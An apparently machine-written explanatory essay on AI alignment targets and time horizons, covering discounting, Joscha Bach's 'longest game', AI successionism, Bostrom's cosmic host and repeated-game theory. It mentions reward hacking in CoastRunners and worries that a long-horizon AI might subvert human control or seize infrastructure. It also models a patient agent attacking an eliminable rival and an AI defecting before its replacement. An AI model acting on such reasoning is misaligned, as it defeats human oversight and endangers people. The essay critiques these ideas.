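# Whether AI Systems Should Be Aligned with the Longest-Horizon Interests of Humanity

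## Whose interests, and over what span of time

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides it into a technical part, building systems that reliably do what they ought to do, and a normative part, deciding what they ought to do. Whether AI should be aligned with the longest-horizon interests of humanity is a normative question. Some people think a very capable AI should serve the distant future, because most of the people it could affect may live then. Others think it should serve the people alive when it is built, and still others think it should do as it is told and leave decisions about the future to humans.

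*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the usual definition of alignment leaves open what or whose values are the proper targets. An alignment target is whatever the makers of an AI mean it to serve, whether instructions, preferences, interests, values, or the good of some person or group.

### Gabriel's list of targets

Gabriel set out six possible targets, mostly with one person and one AI in mind, and gave reasons for dissatisfaction with the first five.

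- Instructions: the AI does what the person tells it to do. King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Gabriel's modern counterpart is an AI trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.
- Expressed intentions: the AI does what the person meant. But people sometimes mean to do harmful or ill-informed things, and an AI that works much faster than people will meet situations for which nobody has formed an intention.
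- Revealed preferences: the AI works out from behaviour what the person prefers. Many different goals fit the same behaviour. People also choose things that harm them, sometimes because they care far too much about the immediate future, and people who have had hard lives may have learned to want little.
- Informed preferences or desires: the AI does what the person would want if rational and well informed. Unfortunately a rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.
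- Interest or well-being: the AI does what is objectively best for the person, which takes in health, security, education, relationships and so on. Stealing may be in someone's interest, though, and that does not entitle them to steal.
- Values: the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair. Developers have mostly aimed at preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the dominant practice and finds it in the main training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. The paper argues for aligning each system with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant,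 instead. Current company documents mix several targets. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, describes models that should understand human intentions and values well enough to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

None of the six targets includes a time span, and the choice of span can change whether an act counts as aligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system did well. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone who judged by consequences would have to call the same system misaligned, and the definition of alignment sets no date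 after which consequences stop counting. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, which addresses hindsight but not changes in human values. Those values shift over decades, and heavy use of AI may itself shift them (Großmann calls this "performative target shift"), so an AI that serves human values in 2100 could be serving values that earlier AI systems helped to produce. Großmann takes such problems as evidence that alignment is not well defined. It seems safer to conclude only that anyone who names a target must also name a time span.

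Gabriel comes closest to this topic when he discusses interests and asks whether only people now alive count, or also "those not yet born". He does not settle the question. Half of the alignment targets he lists make no sense for unborn people, who give no instructions, form no intentions and reveal no preferences. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which the AI company Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models, distinguishes a model's "principals", whose instructions it should give weight to, from other people whose interests it should give weight to. People of the distant future can belong only to the second group.

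Future people might still count indirectly, through living people who care about them. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends starting from what all living humans would want if they knew more, and gives everyone else a say only through the concern of those humans. Gabriel observes in a footnote that such concern probably weakens as the future people become more distant. He thinks it better to count them in their own right, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord: "people matter equally regardless of their temporal location". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) later widened the focus from one user to the needs of users and society together, balanced by principles from a fair process. But "society" can mean its present members or its descendants as well, which leaves open whether future people count.

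### Three meanings of "long-term"

People who want AI to serve the long term may want different things. Suppose a sixty-year-old woman owns an oak woodland and asks an AI how to manage it.

Her own long-term good covers perhaps thirty more years. She may need to pay for care in her eighties, so the best advice could be to fell some mature trees now and invest the money. AI companies most often use the phrase in this sense. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as what the user wants right now, and they contrast this with media and apps that hold people's attention in ways that harm them in the long term.

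The interests of later generations can differ from the owner's. An oak planted this year will be ready to fell in a century or more, so the owner will never make money from it. If the AI gives weight to the people who will live near the wood in 2150, it may recommend that she pay for trees that they will enjoy.

The owner might not be a mortal person. A trust, a university or a state can hold a wood for centuries, and an AI that people keep copying and repairing could last as long. An agent that persists without limit has long-range aims of its own, such as staying solvent and keeping its title to the land. Those aims may suit the neighbours of 2150 well, because a trust that ruins its soil has nothing to sell them, but the trust may instead survive by fencing them out. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has this kind of agent in mind when he speaks of the longest game, which means acting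 as an agent would if its interaction with others had no foreseeable end.

### Beneficiary horizon and planning horizon

Who does the planning also matters. The beneficiary horizon is how far into the future people or agents can live and still have their interests count. The planning horizon is how far ahead the AI pursues outcomes through its own actions. Either horizon can be long while the other is short.

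Suppose an AI helps engineers design a nuclear waste store that has to stay sealed for ten thousand years. The AI checks a calculation, models the groundwater or suggests a thicker seal. Each job takes an afternoon, an engineer reviews the result, and the AI stops. The beneficiary horizon is ten thousand years and the planning horizon is an afternoon. Modelling ten thousand years of groundwater doesn't lengthen the planning horizon, because the AI predicts the distant future but takes no steps of its own to bring it about. An AI that manages one man's pension unsupervised for forty years has a planning horizon of forty years, yet it need not serve the interests of anyone born after him.

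According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude itself to care about humanity as a whole, and they hope that many copies working autonomously could compress decades of scientific progress into a few years, but they also ask it to put human oversight first. A commenter in a discussion of *Claude's new constitution* on the forum LessWrong reported that several acquaintances preferred OpenAI's approach, because an AI with long-term goals can more easily conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. Someone who shares this worry can still want AI to do a great deal for the people of the year 3000, as long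 as the AI doesn't have its own plans for that time.

### The arithmetic of discounting

The claim that later people count leaves open how much they count. Economists express that weight with a discount rate, which Cowen (2007) describes in *Caring about the Distant Future* as a way to compare future costs and benefits with current ones. At a rate of zero, the future counts as much as the present.

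There are several possible reasons to discount. Future people may be richer, or a predicted benefit may never arrive. Pure time preference, written ρ, leaves those reasons aside: it is the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less only because it comes later. The discount factor, δ, expresses the same thing as a weight between 0 and 1, the weight of a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. With periods of one year,

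δ = 1 / (1 + ρ), and a benefit *t* years away has the weight δ^*t*.

At 3% a year, δ is about 0.971. Multiplying 0.971 by itself a hundred times gives roughly 0.05, so a benefit 100 years away counts for about 5% of its present weight. Someone who used this rate for lives would treat saving nineteen people a century from now as about equal to saving one today. Lower rates give very different results:

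| Yearly rate (ρ) | Weight after 25 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 48% | 5% | 0.00004% |
| 1% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

The difference between discount rates of 1% and 0.1% is hard to notice in any one year, but over 500 years it changes the weight of a benefit by a factor of almost ninety. If the world produced the same benefit every year forever, all the years after the first hundred would together make up only 5% of the discounted sum at a 3% rate, but 90% at 0.1%.

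The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981), whose work shaped much of the later debate about future people, thought that results like these discredit discounting future welfare. He noted that at 5% a year, effects on people's welfare next year count for more than a thousand times as much as effects in 200 years (the factor is about 16,000). *The Further Future* gives a starker example, in which one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years at the same rate. The factor over 400 years is actually roughly 300 million, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion, but the correction hardly weakens his objection.

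Discounting future welfare also gives less weight to younger people who are already alive. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, illustrates this with generations spaced 25 years apart. A child's whole life comes about 25 years later than the parent's, so at a discount rate of 3% a year, the lifetime welfare of people over fifty counts for twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Many of those grandchildren are alive now.

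The same δ can describe an agent's patience about its own rewards. An agent with δ close to 1 will give up a gain today for a slightly larger one much later, and it may do so entirely for its own sake. Such an agent can be completely indifferent to other people, whereas giving future people a high weight is a moral judgment about them. The right rate for either purpose has long been disputed.

### People who may never exist

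Discounting depends on when people live. There is a separate disagreement about people whose existence depends on what we do.

On a person-affecting view, we should judge an act by what it does to people who exist or will exist regardless of what we choose. Suppose a couple decide not to have a child, who would probably have been happy, because they like their life as it is. Most people would say the couple have wronged nobody, because there is no child who misses out, and a person-affecting view explains this judgment.

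On an impersonal view, the good of people who may never exist also counts. Suppose a woman is taking a course of medicine that would leave a baby conceived now with a lasting but bearable illness, and her doctor advises her to wait three months. If she waits, a different egg and sperm will produce a different child. Waiting doesn't benefit the child she would otherwise have had, since that child will never exist and would have had a life well worth living. Nearly everyone still thinks she should wait. An impersonal view easily explains this judgment, because a healthy child's life would go better than a sick child's, even if they are different children.

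Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, many impersonal theories try to explain why an act can be wrong even though it harms nobody in particular. But some of these theories have a problem of their own, because they lead to the "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, much happier one.

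The problem grows with the scale of the choice. Serious action on climate change would alter where people work and travel, whom they meet and when they conceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore concludes that such action would probably make no particular future person better off, because different people would be born. Advanced AI would presumably disturb daily life at least as much. After a few generations, there may be hardly anyone who would have existed whatever we chose. A person-affecting view would then count almost only people who are alive now or will be born very soon. Someone who does not discount the future at all can therefore still think that AI should serve the present population. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts such a person-affecting stance to ask how soon to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the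 best human minds in nearly every field.

### Five positions

These choices have produced five main positions. Bach holds that AI should serve the agent that plays the longest game. Longtermists, who give great moral importance to the distant future, want AI to serve everyone who will ever live. Others want it to serve the people alive now, even if that means accepting more risk to later generations. A fourth view is that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and reflected together. The fifth is that AI should have no long-range goals of its own and should carry out limited tasks under human oversight while people decide what to do about the future.

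## The view that AI should serve the agent that plays the longest game

Joscha Bach thinks it would be a mistake to align AI with people. In a 2023 interview with Michaël Trazzi, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, he argued that humans are a "transient" species, and an egotistical and stupid one. He compared them to paperclip maximisers, after a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them. He wants AI to serve the best agent that people and other minds could build together. He identifies this with the agent that plays the longest game, which he said is traditionally called God.

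Bach does not mean the God of any scripture, and he thinks institutions and mythology lead people away from the truth about what God is. He returned to the idea in The Trajectory's podcast interview *Joscha Bach* (2024), subtitled "Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games", part of a series on which minds deserve to steer the future after humanity. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) In Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg — AI, Consciousness and the Cyborg Leviathan* (March 2026), he and Sandberg, a futures researcher, discussed whether there is a single best form of moral coordination, whether that would be God, and whether superintelligences will converge into one.

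### From agency to God

Bach defines agency as the ability to change the future. Living things use this ability mainly to survive, which he describes as keeping entropy at bay. A body, for example, puts off decay by eating and repairing its tissues. An AI has to keep entropy at bay too if it is to continue existing, so Bach thinks AI will join the game that life has always played.

Agents that share a purpose can form a larger agent, as the cells of a body do. In another 2023 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, Bach used cancer to show what happens when the parts stop cooperating. Tumour cells that multiply without restraint thrive for a while, but they eventually kill the body and die with it, so the tumour plays a shorter game than the body. He allowed for exceptions, such as the infectious cancers of Tasmanian devils. People form larger agents too. Bach's taxes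 pay for police who may fine him for speeding, and he approves because without a speed limit, crashes would slow everyone down.

A larger agent doesn't need a body of its own. Bach believes that gods exist in the same sense as personal selves. A self is a model of an agent that one brain maintains and acts on, and a god is a model of an agent that many brains maintain. His example is the Dalai Lama. When a Dalai Lama dies, his advisers choose another person and teach him who he is, and he learns about his past lives from his predecessors' journals. The Dalai Lama therefore lives in one brain after another, while other gods live in many brains at once. *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness* (Bach, 2025) describes life as self-organising software that runs on biological hardware. If Bach is right, an agent is a pattern of organisation that can pass from one body to the next, and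 perhaps into a computer.

People who belong to larger agents can ask which one is best to serve. Bach borrows the idea that God is the best possible agent from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, and adds that God comes about through our actions when we make the best decisions. Aquinas would have rejected this addition because he held that God exists whatever humans do. Bach then treats the best agent as the one that plays the longest game. His reason seems to be that agents shorten their own games when they cheat their partners or use up the resources they depend on, so the agent that lasts longest should be cooperative. He relies on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the prospect of meeting again can make cooperation the better choice, and suggests that people treat each other as if they would be together for eternity.

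The last step in Bach's argument is that minds can discover all this for themselves. He thinks people who reflect deeply will each conclude that they want to play the longest game, that non-human agents can reach the same conclusion, and that all who do become natural allies. He expects that people who had uploaded their minds and freed themselves from human limits would end up with nearly the same outlook, whoever they had been before. On this account, an AI will align itself if its makers give it the capacity to reflect on what it is and what it should serve, so nobody has to load human values into it.

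The weakest step in the argument is the inference that the longest game is the best one. Cyanobacteria have been on Earth for more than two billion years, far longer than any animal, but nobody, including Bach, thinks AI should serve them. He told Lex Fridman that the longest game means keeping entropy at bay "by doing interesting stuff", and he told Trazzi that he wants more complexity and more consciousness in the universe. Many people would share these values, but they are additional to longevity, and a long game can go on without them. For example, a dictatorship with no rivals might last for a very long time without being interesting or kind.

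### Values as the output of a function

Bach wrote in a tweet, which Trazzi read out, that alignment cannot work if people treat moral values as constants. It has to refer instead to the function that generates the values in response to the world. Bach means that people's values depend on their circumstances, roughly as a function's output depends on its input. He said we are born with leanings that reflect the conditions our ancestors lived in, and our surroundings then adjust them. Few people choose their values, he said, because choosing well requires an understanding of history that takes most of a lifetime to acquire.

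He illustrated this with the film *Conan the Barbarian*, whose hero says that the best thing in life is to crush your enemies. Bach finds this a coherent value for a barbarian warrior. Genghis Khan lived by something like it and left many descendants. But barbarian warriors have poor prospects today, so someone who adopted Conan's values could not play a very long game. If thirteenth-century Mongols had aligned an AI with their own values, it would still be trying to conquer Asia, whereas an AI that understood where those values came from could have revised them as conditions changed.

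This resembles the proposal that AI should serve what people would want after reflection, except that Bach doesn't start from what any particular people want. He judges values by whether an agent can play a long game with them. That standard is itself constant, so an AI built on his principle would revise every value except that one.

He and Connor Leahy disagreed about whether anyone can do without such constants. Leahy, who co-founded the open-source AI group EleutherAI and warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, debated him in MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023). Bach later told Trazzi that Leahy's position was that he doesn't want himself or his mother to suffer or die, that other people have other preferences, and that the rest is conflict and negotiation. Bach objected that nobody can simply posit a preference, and that "I steal because I like chocolate" is not a moral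 argument. He added that preferences can change, and that adults change their own. A child may refuse to go to the dentist, but parents who would rather stay at home make themselves want to go because their child needs healthy teeth.

Trazzi thought this missed Leahy's point. In Trazzi's account, Leahy tests theories against a few simple moral judgments. If a theory implies that he should sacrifice his mother, he concludes that the theory is wrong and looks for another. Bach answered that everyone has to make way eventually, since each person is one stage in a family line. This reply is weak because Leahy can accept that preferences change and that mothers die, and still ask why he should give up this particular preference for the sake of a longer game.

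Bach also seems to have preferences of the kind he criticises. Trazzi asked whether he would accept ten dollars for the death of his dog if everyone in the family then forgot that the dog had existed. Bach said no and gave no reason. It is hard to see how the trade would shorten any game, since nobody would remember it and nobody's trust would suffer. He has been a vegetarian since he was fourteen because he doesn't want cows to suffer needlessly, and he admitted that he has no rational argument that others should put animal suffering above their own nutrition. He also told Fridman that values are instruments for bringing about a world that you like. That still makes values depend on what someone likes, which is roughly where Leahy started.

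Leahy also had a practical complaint. He told Bach that an AGI everyone could trust would be wonderful, but someone has to work out how to build it, and "if you don't do that, you die, Joscha". Bach agreed that good AGI will not happen by magic, but said that he expects to die within about thirty years anyway. This reply confuses one person's death with extinction. Bach can accept dying of old age because his children will carry on the family line. If AI killed everyone, there would be no line to carry on, so the same reasoning should make him alarmed about extinction.

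### A mortal player and a missing "ought"

Trazzi also objected that each person is in a finite game because, as Bach keeps reminding people, they will die. Cheating can be advantageous near the end of a finite game. Someone with a few months to live, for example, has little to fear from revenge.

Bach replied by talking about the film *Barbie*, whose heroine has everything she wants and then becomes afraid of death. He said that if life consists of collecting toys, it has no point once it ends. He regards pleasure as a reward the brain produces to make us do things, and he thinks the real purpose of those things is to carry agency into the future, for example by raising children or making sure that consciousness on Earth survives. He compared someone who wins by being mean and leaves nothing behind to a tapeworm without offspring.

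This answer changes who the player is. The dying man is in a finite game, while his family, or life on Earth, is in a much longer one. Bach has given him a good reason to behave well to the end if he already cares about his grandchildren, but if he cares only about himself, Bach can call him short-sighted without having shown that he is making a mistake. The objection is weaker for an AI that its owners can copy and repair indefinitely, though no player lasts forever. Bach himself puts the probability of doom at one, given enough time, because of how the physical universe works.

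A second objection comes from the philosopher David Hume, who observed that statements about what is never by themselves imply what ought to be. Bach accepted part of this. People commit theft and murder, he said, but it doesn't follow that these are good. He insisted, however, that every "ought" has to take account of what is possible and what will follow from our choices, and in that sense has to come from an "is". He suggested that the purpose of agency may be to minimise free energy, a term from theoretical neuroscience. He explained this as making the most of your circumstances for the type of agent you are, so that you can control more of the future.

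Facts limit what we ought to do but leave many options open. No one has a duty to do the impossible, and a parent who knows nothing about teeth might neglect their child's. But even if science proved that cooperative agents last longer, you would have to assume that you ought to last before concluding that you ought to cooperate, and no discovery about agents establishes that assumption. Bach could say that agents which don't try to last soon disappear, so nearly every agent around to consider the question will want to last. That explains why the desire is common, but a person who would rather have a short and generous life is still not making an error.

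### Golems and the next ten years

Bach does not think existing AI could fill this role. He called today's systems golems, after the clay servants of Jewish legend that obey whatever script their maker places under their tongue. If we give them the wrong script, he said, they may make things worse and be difficult to stop. He expects stupid AI to do a lot of things before anyone builds the kind that can question itself. In a 2025 talk, Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach presents "Machine Consciousness and Beyond"*, he argued that self-organising agents need consciousness, which he regards as a fairly simple process that makes a mind coherent. He also argued that current language models only simulate experience, using material from human texts. He would like researchers to start with something like an artificial cat, which would have its own wishes but good reasons to get along with people.

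Trazzi also asked what the long game would look like in ten years, and Bach said, "I have no idea." He said he had no solution for humanity and no recipes for anyone else, and that in daily life he mostly tries to raise his children and be good to his friends and family. Trazzi remarked that these values were close to Leahy's.

It was an honest answer, but it gives developers nothing to train for. They can test whether an AI follows instructions, but if they wanted it to serve the longest game, they would have to let the AI decide what that game requires. Bach expects this because he thinks the AI will be smarter than us. People would then be unable to check its decisions. If the AI said the long game required it to take over the power grid, people who cannot see ten years ahead could not tell whether it had discovered something important or was making an excuse.

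### Whether humans stay in the game

An AI that served the agent playing the longest game would serve humans only as long as that agent had a place for them. Bach said that a far more advanced consciousness, if it is able to love us, "might decide to keep us around". He hopes that it will, and he wants AI to see for itself that cooperating with us is right, without payment or false beliefs about us. He said it was possible but not very likely that a hostile AGI would exterminate us. But he also told Trazzi that, in the best possible case, we gradually evolve into something we no longer care about, whose incentives and tastes are foreign to us.

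Bach compared AGI to photosynthesis. He said that before photosynthesis evolved, life was mostly simple films of microbes, some of them feeding on chemicals at undersea vents. Photosynthesis displaced many of these microbes but made plants, animals and eventually humans possible. A microbe that foresaw this might have wanted to delay it for a few billion years, and Bach thinks it would have been wrong. He said that from the point of view of Gaia, his name for life on Earth as a whole, humans are at best something like a tapeworm, and our presence prevents other intelligent species from emerging.

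Trazzi said that with different odds, a 10% chance of becoming the new kind of organism and a 90% chance that everyone would die, the microbe would not press the button. Bach did not dispute these numbers and moved on to the forests in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Maximising the expected length of conscious life can mean accepting a very high risk of human extinction. Suppose conscious life on Earth would last 10 million years without AGI and a billion years if AGI goes well. Suppose also that pressing a button would create AGI, with a 10% chance that it goes well and a 90% chance that everybody dies. Pressing it would give an expected 100 million years, ten times as many as not pressing it. A player who maximised expected length would press the button, though very few living people would want them to.

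But the same player should not hurry. If a century of safety research raised the chance of success from 10% to 11%, it would add 10 million years on average in exchange for a delay of only a hundred. Bach nonetheless opposes delay. He asked Trazzi whether anything had ever got better because people delayed it. He also fears that humanity might lose its last chance to build AGI if there is another AI winter, a period in which interest and funding collapse, because we may not be able to sustain advanced technology for many more decades. If the opportunity is that brief, a long-game player should hurry. Bach offered little evidence that it is, beyond his general view that humanity is living like a swarm of locusts and will crash.

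Whether Bach's proposal serves "the longest-horizon interests of humanity" depends on what counts as humanity. Bach has written that he doesn't want to die, but that he wants even more for our "mind children", the AIs that come after us, to live. When Trazzi asked whether he cared about them more than about his own children, he said that he cares about all his children. If AIs count as our descendants, then a future run by AIs can be a human success, just as parents may be delighted when their children surpass them. But parents don't usually expect their children to replace other people's families. For people who think of humanity as the human species, or as the people they know and those people's descendants, Bach's proposal serves someone else's interests, which may happen to coincide with theirs.

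### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory, goes further than Bach and thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and wise that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. He expects it to exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and to have greater moral value as a result. Like Bach, he infers that what lasts longer is better, so cyanobacteria are a problem for his view too. But Faggella says plainly that humanity would hand over control, while Bach leaves our fate to whichever agent plays the longest game.

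In September 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article from May 2026, the former congressman Brad Carson told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool that allows humans to flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Vox calls the people in that room "AI successionists". They regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, and they object to aligning it with human aims because AIs might become our moral superiors.

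*Why I am not a successionist*, an essay on the same movement, accepts that a worthy successor would be worth building if human extinction were almost certain anyway. But it rejects choosing a successor because it would be better, and prefers a future in which our actual descendants settle other planets, even if that happens more slowly and produces less total good. Some people reply that anyone who is glad that apes evolved into humans should also welcome a faster version of the same process. But no ape ever had to decide whether to replace its own children, and a person can consistently be glad that humans evolved and refuse to replace people who are alive now.

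People can also want wiser successors without wanting them to replace humanity. Joe Carlsmith, co-author of *Claude's Constitution*, subtitled his interview in Faggella's series, *The Trajectory*, "A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the 'Successor'". A civilisation can include humans, and its values can change as its members learn more.

### The cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also thinks that human welfare should not be AI's only concern, but he focuses on other beings that may exist rather than on the far future. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in outline form, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", his name for the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be very old civilisations elsewhere in an infinite universe, the operators of a simulation that we live in, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks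 these beings may have norms, either because advanced minds tend to develop similar values or because they coordinate, perhaps without ever meeting, by predicting one another's actions.

Bostrom gives several reasons to respect such norms. One is prudence, since the host may be able to affect what happens to us. Another is courtesy. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. And if there are objective moral truths, beings who know far more than we do about everything else probably know more about those too. He therefore wants any superintelligence we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects the host's norms and contributes to the wider community. He suggests that caring only about humans and other life on Earth might be selfish, just as caring only about oneself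 is.

This leaves more room for humans than Bach's proposal does. A good citizen has some resources of its own to spend as it likes, and Bostrom observes that humans would be content with a modest share. Most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. However, he also describes a limiting case in which a superintelligence fully aligned with the host concludes that the host would prefer it not to exist and shuts itself down, which would presumably harm anyone who depended on it.

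Bostrom thinks that whether we build superintelligence a century sooner or later probably matters little to the host, but that anything that makes us more likely never to build it could matter a lot. Both judgments fit an agent with a very long horizon. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, the leading developer is a year ahead and voluntarily stops to check its safety mechanisms, and the pause soon ends because competitors catch up. In the other, governments impose a global moratorium, during which opinion may harden and enforcement agencies may grow. The second pause is more likely to become permanent, so he thinks the host would like it less. He leaves open whether going faster or slower would give the eventual superintelligence a character the host prefers.

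All of this depends on a long chain of doubtful assumptions. Advanced civilisations would have to reason in similar enough ways, coordinate across enormous distances and care what happens in places they don't control. Their preferences would have to give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence would have to be able to find out what they are. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a reply from the other side would take about 200,000 years. Civilisations that cannot talk to each other can try to predict each other's behaviour, but prediction works best between similar minds, and evolution on Earth has produced minds as different as those of humans and octopuses. Some civilisations might stay at home, hide from the others or lose interest in the outside world. Bostrom allows that members of the host might conflict, though he thinks they could still agree on some norms.

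If one civilisation were so powerful that all the others obeyed it, we would have a prudential reason to obey it too, but it is much less clear that we would have a moral one. A superintelligence might also not be able to work out by reasoning alone whether there is a host. It might need to detect signals from other civilisations, and astronomers have found none. Until it detected such signals, an AI that claimed to follow the host's norms would be following its own guess about them, and humans would find that guess as hard to check as an AI's judgment about the longest game.

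## Whether patience makes an agent cooperative

Bach claims that the agent with the longest time horizon would treat others well. His claim relies on a result from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. The result is sound, but only under conditions that a very patient and very powerful agent may not meet.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two traders send each other a parcel every month. Each can cooperate by sending good cloth or defect by sending rags, and neither sees the other's parcel before posting their own. The table gives one trader's payoff for a month.

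| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other trader does, a trader gets more by sending rags, either 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. Two self-interested traders who trade only once will therefore both send rags and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to confess.

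Trading every month makes retaliation possible. Suppose each trader sends good cloth until the other sends rags, and from then on sends rags for ever. With a discount factor of δ per month, honest trade is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ),

while cheating brings 5 this month and 1 in every later month, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Honesty is at least as good when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

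δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, honest trade is worth 30 and cheating 14, but at δ = 0.3, honest trade is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4. No threat works better than permanent retaliation, because a trader can always get at least 1 a month by sending rags. Honest trade lasts only if both traders are patient enough. A trader with δ = 0.3 will cheat whatever a partner with δ = 0.99 threatens.

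The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another round. A trader who doesn't mind waiting, but thinks each month has a 10% chance of being the last, should act as if δ were 0.9. Experimenters therefore vary patience in the laboratory by telling people how likely the game is to continue. In one experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó, people in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when another round was more likely. Later researchers accept this evidence, which supports Bach's view.

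Cooperation breaks down when the traders know which round is the last. Suppose they know that they will trade exactly a hundred times. In month 100 there are no future trades to protect, so both send rags. Both can foresee this in month 99, so honesty that month earns no reward either, and they send rags then too. The same reasoning applies to month 98, and so on back to the first month. An unknown last round does not have this effect, so mortality alone does not prevent cooperation. But if a company told a self-interested AI the date of its replacement, the AI could reason backward from that date in the same way.

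Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) noted in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that anecdotes and experiments suggest people often cooperate even in long games with a fixed end. One explanation is that neither player is quite sure the other is rational. If there is a small chance that your partner will cooperate until cheated and then never again, you do better by cooperating for most of the game, and your partner does better by keeping you unsure.

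### Harsh arrangements can be stable too

Patience makes honest trade possible but doesn't guarantee it. The traders could still send each other rags every month forever. If each expects rags from the other, neither gains by sending good cloth, however patient they are.

The folk theorem makes this general. In any game, there is a lowest payoff to which the other players can hold you down (1 a month in the trading game). If players are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives everyone more than this minimum can be stable, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version in which the threats also have to be credible, so that players would want to carry them out. This version always holds for two players, and it holds for more under a further condition. In their two-player proof, if either player cheats, both hold each other down for a fixed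 number of rounds and then return to the original arrangement.

In some of these outcomes, one trader exploits the other. Suppose the first trader sends good cloth every month while the second alternates between good cloth and rags, and if either breaks the pattern, both send rags forever. The first averages 1.5 a month and the second 4. At δ = 0.6 this arrangement isn't stable, though equal trade would be. In a month when the second trader is due to send good cloth, the first can get about 6.5 in total by cheating and only 4.7 by going along. At δ = 0.9 going along is worth 15.8 and cheating 14, so the exploitation lasts. The first trader is now patient enough to accept rags in some months in order to keep getting good cloth in others.

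Under the theorem, an infinitely repeated game "has many different equilibrium outcomes" (Rasmusen 1992), and patience doesn't determine which one the players reach. Doubts about the other player's rationality don't determine it either. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, given the right kind of suspected irrationality, almost any of the same outcomes can be stable in a long finite game, even when the suspicion is very slight. Bach expects patient minds to converge on one way of living together. If they do, something other than patience will have to bring them there, such as shared values, a common history or an agreement.

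### When the victim cannot retaliate

Everything so far assumes that a player who has been cheated will still be around next month. Suppose instead that two agents share a territory, and that one of them can start a single fight which it is sure to win. The fight costs it 20. Afterwards the loser is gone, and the winner gets 1 more in every later round than it would have had by sharing. The extra income is worth

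δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ).

An agent with δ = 0.9 values the benefit at 9, which is less than the cost of 20, so it keeps the peace. An agent with δ = 0.99 values it at 99 and attacks. The break-even point is δ = 20/21, or about 0.952, which corresponds to a discount rate of 5% a year if each round lasts a year. More patience could only help honest trade in the trading game, but here it can make a peaceful agent attack, because the cost of the fight comes once and the benefit continues forever.

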